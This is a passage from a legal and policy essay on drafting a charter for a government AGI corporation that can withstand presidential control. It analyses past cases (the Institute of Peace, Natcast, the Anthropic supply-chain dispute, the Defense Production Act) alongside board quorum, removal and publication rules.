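
*Slaughter* then removed Howell's fallback ground, which was that *Humphrey's Executor* protected the directors even if the institute did belong to the executive branch. Her main ground survives because Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but it has to overcome the appeals judges' view of foreign affairs. The case was still open in late July 2026, and no later ruling appears to have resolved it.

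### What the institute's design teaches

An AGI charter should not give serving federal officials seats on the board. It should also base the quorum on the total number of seats, filled or vacant. The institute's statute set the quorum at a majority of "members of the Board", which could be read to exclude vacant seats. If the statute had required eight members to be present, the three officials could not have claimed to act for the board.

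Before the full ruling, Howell pointed out another problem with the removal clause. One of its procedures gave members of Congress a role in dismissing directors, and *Myers* casts doubt on any such role. A drafter who wants a check on dismissal should give it to the board or a court.

The soft-power reasoning could apply to much of an AGI project's work. Fellowships for foreign researchers, free access for allied universities and safety talks with Chinese laboratories would all look like influence abroad if Congress had described them as serving American interests. The charter should leave such programs to the State Department and keep "United States" out of the project's name. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a side project on verifying international AI agreements, which would be particularly risky for a nonprofit that relied on having no executive power. The drawback of leaving these programs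 out is that the project's scientists would have less opportunity to persuade foreign laboratories to adopt their safety methods, though they could still publish them.

A quick ruling matters even more for an AGI project than it did for the institute. Howell ruled about two months after the takeover. A court can order an agency to return a building, but it cannot reliably recover model weights after an installed chief executive has let the Defense Department copy them. The charter could require six directors to approve any transfer of weights, and the project could store the weights so that copying them requires keys held by several directors. Those precautions might protect the weights for the weeks it takes to reach a judge.

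### Natcast and the missing authorization

The president appointed none of Natcast's trustees, so he could not dismiss them. His administration instead claimed that the nonprofit should never have existed.

The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing and research, required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center. In 2023 the department decided that a new independent nonprofit should run the center. The department chose a committee to select trustees, who incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware that October.

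On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, the department agreed to pay Natcast up to $7.4 billion over ten years. Its lawyers tried to protect the agreement from the next administration by requiring payments in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. They also left out the usual clause letting the government end a contract for convenience, and allowed termination only for listed reasons.

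Those terms are close to the ones that would strengthen the operator of an AGI laboratory, and they failed within eight months. In a letter dated 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Natcast, the nonprofit, that the agreement had been void from the start and that the department would not honor it (Lutnick, 2025, *Natcast CEO Letter*). He argued that Natcast lacked the specific congressional authorization that the Government Corporation Control Act requires. The Department of Commerce announced that it was immediately transferring the center to its own standards institute.

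The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) set out the legal case a week later. This office, part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice to the executive branch. Its argument had these steps:

1. Congress told the department to establish a center, but never mentioned a corporation to run it. Elsewhere in the same law, it expressly told the energy secretary to create a nonprofit foundation.
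2. The department established Natcast even though private people signed the papers. It had selected the committee and given the trustees a 249-page guide with ready-made bylaws, which they largely adopted.
3. Natcast acted as an agency because it performed a task Congress had given the department, with the department's money.

The argument about authorization is strong. The claim that the department "established" Natcast is more open to dispute, because the same office had earlier told Commerce informally that the arrangement complied with the law, while warning that the question was close. It withdrew that advice in 2025. The next president's lawyers can change an executive branch legal opinion that a founder relies on.

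The office also described a dilemma for any agency that sets up a nonprofit to spend public money. If the agency keeps significant control, the nonprofit may violate the Control Act. If the agency gives up control, the arrangement may violate the private nondelegation doctrine. Express authorization from Congress solves the first problem but not the second.

Lutnick's complaint about accountability also deserves some weight. Trump's voters elected him partly to change how the government spends money, and a ten-year commitment signed in the last week of the previous administration was hard to defend to them. The same restrictions on termination would be much easier to justify in a charter that Congress had debated and passed.

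No court ruled on either side's case. Five weeks after the letter, Natcast was closing without a legal fight, according to *74 billion chips initiative stolen* (2025), a press report reposted on a blog. A person familiar with the industry said companies were afraid to object because they might lose their own CHIPS funding. The department had paid out only $50 million of the $7.4 billion, so it could withhold nearly all the money without having to recover it.

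A year later, GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce still lacked a sufficiently detailed plan to re-establish the center that Congress had ordered. Declaring an AGI nonprofit unlawful could similarly leave the United States with no project for a year. A president racing China might hesitate to do that, but one who disliked the project's safety rules and preferred a private company might not.

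Natcast's failure is the easiest of the three to prevent. Congress has often written that a secretary "shall establish a nonprofit corporation" and then named it, as it did for the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research. Congress should use those words in an AGI charter and name the corporation again in the law that funds it.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Institute of Peace | Natcast |
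|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the board | The president, with the Senate | The president and Senate for twelve seats; three went with federal offices | A committee that the Commerce Department selected |
| Limit on dismissal by the president | None in the statute; a bylaw came too late | Grounds and procedures in the statute | The president appointed no trustees |
| Work | Grants to American broadcasters | Research, training and mediation, much of it abroad | Semiconductor research and grants |
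| Main source of money | Congress, two years ahead | Congress, yearly | The Commerce Department |
| What ended its independence | Congress canceled its money | Officials on its board took it over | Commerce declared its agreement void |

The administration took control of the institute within days, even though the institute had the strongest clause protecting its directors from removal. The broadcasting corporation's directors kept their seats for months without any such clause. This was partly because Trump ignored the institute's clause and the appeals judges thought it probably unconstitutional, but the makeup of the boards mattered more at the start. After the dismissals, only administration officials remained on the institute's board, while the broadcasting corporation still had two outside directors and a chief executive who refused to cooperate.

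The work each body did affected how the courts handled its case. Moss could decide the broadcasting case under local nonprofit law without asking whether funding radio stations is executive work. The institute's activities abroad gave the appeals judges a constitutional reason to side with the president. An AGI nonprofit with directors appointed by the president would probably face the constitutional question too, since the government would have strong reason to describe AGI as a matter of national security.

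Having private parties appoint most directors avoids that dispute. The administration could not dismiss Natcast's trustees, but it challenged the contract instead, which suggests that an independent board protects a nonprofit much less when one department provides nearly all the money.

An endowment could reduce the project's dependence on federal money, but probably not by enough. At a 5 percent annual payout, it would take a $200 billion endowment to support spending of $10 billion a year, and a frontier laboratory could easily spend more than $10 billion a year on chips and power. Sales could cover some of the cost once the project had a useful model. Until then, a smaller endowment could reasonably pay for safety staff, lawyers and secure storage of the weights, so that a cut in federal money would stop new training runs before it stopped the safety checks on them.

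## A sample charter tested against seven presidential moves

Many of a charter's weak points show up only when someone works out how a determined president would get around each clause. The sample charter below, which nobody has proposed, creates a government-owned AGI corporation that runs its own laboratory and sells access to its models.

- Board. The president nominates nine directors and the Senate confirms them.
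- Terms. Directors serve six years. Three terms end on 30 June of every odd-numbered year.
- Dismissal. The president may dismiss a director only for neglect of duty or misconduct.
- Quorum. The board can act only when six directors are present, and it decides by a majority of those present.
- Management. The board chooses the chief executive and can dismiss him at any time.

A president who wanted control could dismiss directors, leave seats empty or name acting members, have a new board replace the chief executive, or give orders to the staff. He could also use a federal contract, issue an order under the Defense Production Act, or go to court.

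### Counting the seats

Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case*, an essay written before the ruling, explains that Congress staggered terms so that each president could replace some members of a commission, but not all, in a single term. The sample charter only technically achieves this, because a president who takes office in January 2029 can fill three seats that summer and three more in the summer of 2031. He will then have chosen six of the nine directors without dismissing anyone, and will have about 18 months left in office.

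On a board of nine with evenly spaced terms, the number of seats that open in four years is 36 divided by the term length in years. Six-year terms give a president six seats, nine-year terms give him four, and twelve-year terms give him three. Terms must be longer than 7.2 years to keep a one-term president below a majority. Ending six-year terms in even-numbered years would delay the president's sixth seat until June 2032, less than seven months before he left office.

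None of this limits the president in office when Congress passes the charter. He fills all nine seats at the start, some for shortened first terms.

| What the president does | Directors | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Fills seats as terms end | Three of his own in 2029, six in 2031 | He controls it from mid-2031 |
| Makes no nominations | Six left after June 2029, three after June 2031 | It stops in 2031, or sooner if one director leaves |
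| Dismisses three | Six left | It can act only if all six attend |
| Dismisses four | Five left | It cannot act |
| Dismisses all nine | None until the Senate confirms successors | It can act again after six confirmations |

The president can stop the board from acting by dismissing four of its nine directors, because the remaining five are one short of a quorum. To take control, the president needs six loyal directors. Five would be a majority, but the other four could prevent a meeting by staying away.

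### Moves against the board and the chief executive

Whether the president may dismiss directors without cause depends on the untested argument that running a laboratory is not an executive function. While a court considers that argument, the remaining directors must decide whether to keep treating dismissed members as directors. Point of Order cites the law professor Samuel Bray, who argues that an illegal removal does not change an officer's legal status. On that view, if the president dismissed four directors, the other five could keep counting them and meet as a board of nine.

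But if a court later upheld the dismissals, those meetings would have lacked a quorum, and anyone harmed by a decision could challenge it. Directors might reasonably take that risk to halt a training run already under way, but they should be much more reluctant to take it to approve one.

The president could leave board seats empty without making any legal argument. The charter could let directors stay until their successors arrive, so that missing nominations would not stop the board. But the president could then leave a director in place after their term expired, for as long as that director pleased him. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate can stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees, and letting directors stay would weaken that influence.

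The sample charter also does not expressly ban acting directors, so the president could try to install one, as he did at the two foundations.

The chief executive is secure only as long as the board is. The Voice of America ruling supports a rule that only the board can dismiss him, but six new directors could dismiss him and appoint a successor at their first meeting. Because the charter requires only a majority of the directors present, four votes are enough if only six attend.

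### Orders to the staff

A president who cannot replace the chief executive may give orders directly to the staff. After one phone call from the White House, an engineer with the right access could copy the model's weights or start a training run, and she may not know whether the caller has authority over her. The sample charter gives the board the power to manage but does not prohibit anyone else from giving staff instructions.

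Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for technical staff with safety concerns. It would have to resolve each complaint, not merely record it, and a representative would speak for the employee so she could remain anonymous. Staff could also use the channel to report improper orders.

She also suggests adapting CRITIC, a government system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AGI corporation could use a similar system to send an engineer's report to all nine directors at once. Anyone in government could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, and the president can give orders to that agency. The board would therefore have to run its own system.

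### Pressure through a contract

A federal contract lets the government pressure the corporation without changing its board. The clearest recent example is the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, a private company whose directors the president does not appoint.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for Anthropic's AI model, Claude, barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

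That fall the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to agree by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

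Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat. The military was to keep using Anthropic's services for a six-month transition period.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on almost every claim. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, had not given it a hearing first, and had misused a statute about risks from adversaries. A week later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains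 a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers risks from "any person", so the department did not need to show hostile intent. The majority disagreed with the California court about motive, concluding that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

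The government's case has some force. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude would not answer some questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a violation of its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. According to the California court, the refusals involved a general commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

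A military that fears refusals has good reason to choose another supplier, and the California court agreed that it was free to do so. But that fear does not explain why a defense contractor should be unable to buy Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

The appeal is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. But the government needed only one win to create legal risks for contractors that use Anthropic's models (Herbert Smith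 Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

These measures worked by taking away Anthropic's customers, and did not let the government replace its managers or retrain its models. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company with many private customers may survive such a loss, but an AGI corporation that earned most of its income from the Defense Department probably could not.

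The ban on contractors' other business with the corporation would be even more dangerous. Large cloud companies have defense contracts, so such a broad ban could deprive the corporation of data centers as well as customers. The California court has blocked that part. The charter could rule out this kind of ban by prohibiting agencies from penalizing companies for supplying the corporation, while leaving each agency free to stop buying from the corporation itself.

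### A Defense Production Act order

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" because presidents of both parties have widened the meaning of defense. For example, Ekonomim's *Trump'tan ulusal güvenlik gerekçesiyle petrol sektörüne müdahale* reports that Trump used the act's purchase and subsidy provisions to support domestic oil production, refining and logistics.

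The power that would matter most to an AGI corporation is compulsion. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, divides it into priority orders, which move the government to the front of the queue, and broader powers to make companies accept contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies use priority orders regularly. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain. How well an order would stand up in court depends on its content:

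- Serving the Defense Department before other customers. This is an ordinary priority order, and the corporation would almost certainly have to comply.
- Supplying an existing model without limits on its use. The government would call this the same product on different terms. The corporation would answer that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.
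- Retraining a model to remove its safety training, or training a new one. This looks much more like a demand for a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.
- Giving up chips or data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might monopolize computing power under the act and so prevent large training runs outside a government project. He could also use the power against the AGI corporation by sending its chips to a private laboratory that he preferred. She adds that lawyers dispute whether such measures would work in practice.

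The corporation could challenge an order, but it would probably have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes come within days. Even a few days may be too late if the order is to hand over weights. Even without an order, the mere availability of a power can give the government enough leverage in negotiations, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes.

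The president has this power only by statute, so Congress can limit it without protecting anyone from dismissal. The charter could leave the corporation subject to priority orders for services it already sells but exempt it from any order to train or retrain a model, transfer weights or surrender computing equipment. In a war, the government would then need the board's agreement or a new law to make the corporation do any of these. The extension Rozenshtein cites ran only through September 2026, so a drafter must check the act's current text and expiry date.

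### Going to court

The president's remaining option is a lawsuit to remove directors or dissolve the corporation. Dissolution would be hard to win because Congress, unlike with Natcast, would have created the corporation by name. Removing directors would be easier. The Justice Department could sue those who stayed on after being dismissed, as it sued three at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and ask the court to declare the for-cause clause invalid.

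If the government won, the court would probably strike the removal clause and leave the corporation's powers alone. Point of Order argues that courts should instead leave the clause alone, because an independent agency's existence harms nobody, and wait until the agency uses an improper power against a private party, then stop it from using that power. It also objects that judges who strike a removal clause have to guess what Congress would have wanted. Judges would have to make the same guess about the sample charter, because it has no instruction about which clauses should survive.

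### The same moves against a private board

In a second version of the charter, the president appoints four of the nine directors, universities choose the other five, and the corporation has no governmental powers. Suppose the president's four seats expire over three cycles, two in one cycle and one in each of the others. In four years he fills two or three seats, short of a majority. If he nominates no one, six or seven directors remain, so he can't stop the board that way in a single term.

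A clause barring the president from dismissing his four appointees would probably be valid. But if courts struck it down or Congress left it out, he could dismiss all four and leave the board one director short of its quorum of six. Lowering the quorum to five would let the private directors continue without him. The charter should also require five votes instead of a majority of those present, because otherwise his four appointees could outvote the other two directors at a meeting of six and dismiss the chief executive.

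A presidential order to the staff would have no more legal force than one to the staff of any private company. If Congress had expressly authorized the corporation, a suit to dissolve it would also be difficult. The president would therefore turn to contracts and the Defense Production Act, or put pressure on the board.

A recent episode at the chipmaker Nvidia suggests that such pressure can affect a private company's choice of chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Trump called into a board meeting to urge the return of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November 2026. Defense officials had reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage, for example by forcing Nvidia to shift production to military projects.

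That last claim is disputed. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and that it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia. The president's call to the board is enough to worry a drafter, because a private AGI board that depended on federal goodwill for chips or contracts would find such a call hard to ignore.

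### A charter without removal protection

The redrafted charter for the government corporation drops the for-cause clause and assumes that the president can dismiss any director at any time. It relies instead on rules about how the corporation acts.

| Device | Rule in the new charter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | The Senate confirms all nine directors for nine-year terms, one ending each year; no acting directors | Seats may stay empty for months |
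| Supermajority | Six votes, whatever the vacancies, to approve a large training run, transfer weights or dismiss the chief executive | Four directors can block any of these |
| Quorum | Six directors for major decisions; three to halt a run or keep security and payroll going | Losing four directors freezes new work |
| Published orders | A federal instruction takes effect seven days after publication, unless it is an order to halt | A week's delay, even in an emergency |
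| Required procedures | A finished safety case, outside review and 30 days' notice before each large run | Up to a month for each run |
| Limits on powers | No licensing, compulsory purchases or military operations | No control over rivals, and slower supplies |

Senate confirmation is useful for directors but would backfire for the chief executive. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may require it for inferior officers. But under the Constitution, the president nominates every officer the Senate confirms, so requiring confirmation for the chief executive would take the choice away from the board.

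With nine-year terms, a one-term president appoints four directors, two short of the six votes he needs. He can get the other two by dismissing two opponents, but only if the Senate confirms their replacements. The Congressional Research Service observes that if a board has a party limit, a supermajority rule can also force the president's party to win over a member of the minority party. This check works only as long as the minority members are independent of the president. A drawback of the supermajority rule is that four directors can keep an incompetent chief executive in his job.

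The publication rule needs an exception for emergencies, but it must be narrow because a president will claim an emergency whenever the rule is inconvenient. The Defense Department said it had to exclude Anthropic immediately. The California court found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had no less restrictive option. The new charter therefore exempts only orders to stop work, which are much less likely to help someone seize power. Classified orders would go to all nine directors and the congressional intelligence committees instead of being published, so that a president could not avoid scrutiny by classifying an order. The Treasury would pay appropriated money on fixed dates so that the president could not withhold it.

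Courts can excuse a failure to follow required procedures. In the Anthropic dispute, the department did not take steps that the second statute required, and the D.C. Circuit treated the omission as harmless error. The charter should therefore say that a training run or transfer approved without the required steps is void, and let directors and employees ask a court to stop it.

The notice periods could add 180 days of waiting a year if the project did six large runs, each with its own 30 days, and handled them one after another. Reviewers could shorten the wait by starting on the next run while the current one was still going. But if a safety team then found a serious fault in the current run, it might have to repeat much of the work for the next one.

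Dropping the for-cause clause helps because it leaves the Justice Department nothing to challenge in a suit over removal. The president could still freeze the project in an afternoon by dismissing four directors. To start a run that the board opposed, he would need six willing directors, a finished safety case and a month's public notice.

### Who the board would answer to

Critics of independent agencies have long complained that nobody can hold them responsible. Point of Order describes a well-known version of this complaint from the Brownlow Committee, which advised Franklin Roosevelt on managing the government. Its report appeared less than two years after the 1935 ruling that protected FTC commissioners. The committee objected that independent commissions both made policy, for which they should answer to the president, and judged cases, which they should do independently of him. It proposed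 splitting the commissions and moving their policy work into the departments, but Congress declined.

An AGI charter could borrow the split, as Hastings-Woodhouse does by giving her board only questions of technical safety and leaving the uses of AI to the executive branch. The two overlap, since how much risk to accept to stay ahead of China is a question of policy as well as engineering. But voters would still have someone to blame for most of the decisions that affect them.

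The redrafted board can refuse an order from the president, but the president and Congress together can overrule it. If the directors reject a training run, for example, the president and a majority of both houses can pass a law ordering it, although opponents in the Senate may delay the bill.

The president also keeps the power to dismiss directors who abuse their position. If directors were building secret loyalties into the project's models, he could remove them the same day, without proving neglect or misconduct. For-cause protection would make that harder, which is a reason to prefer the redraft even if a court would have upheld the original clause.

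The complaint that the board would answer only to Congress is harder to address. Senators who confirm directors and committees that control the budget can ask for favors, such as a data center in a member's home state. The corporation's own revenue would reduce that influence. The charter could also apply the publication rule to members of Congress, so a senator's request about a particular run or contract would become public within seven days. Some influence would remain, because the senators who could protect the board from a president would also confirm its directors.
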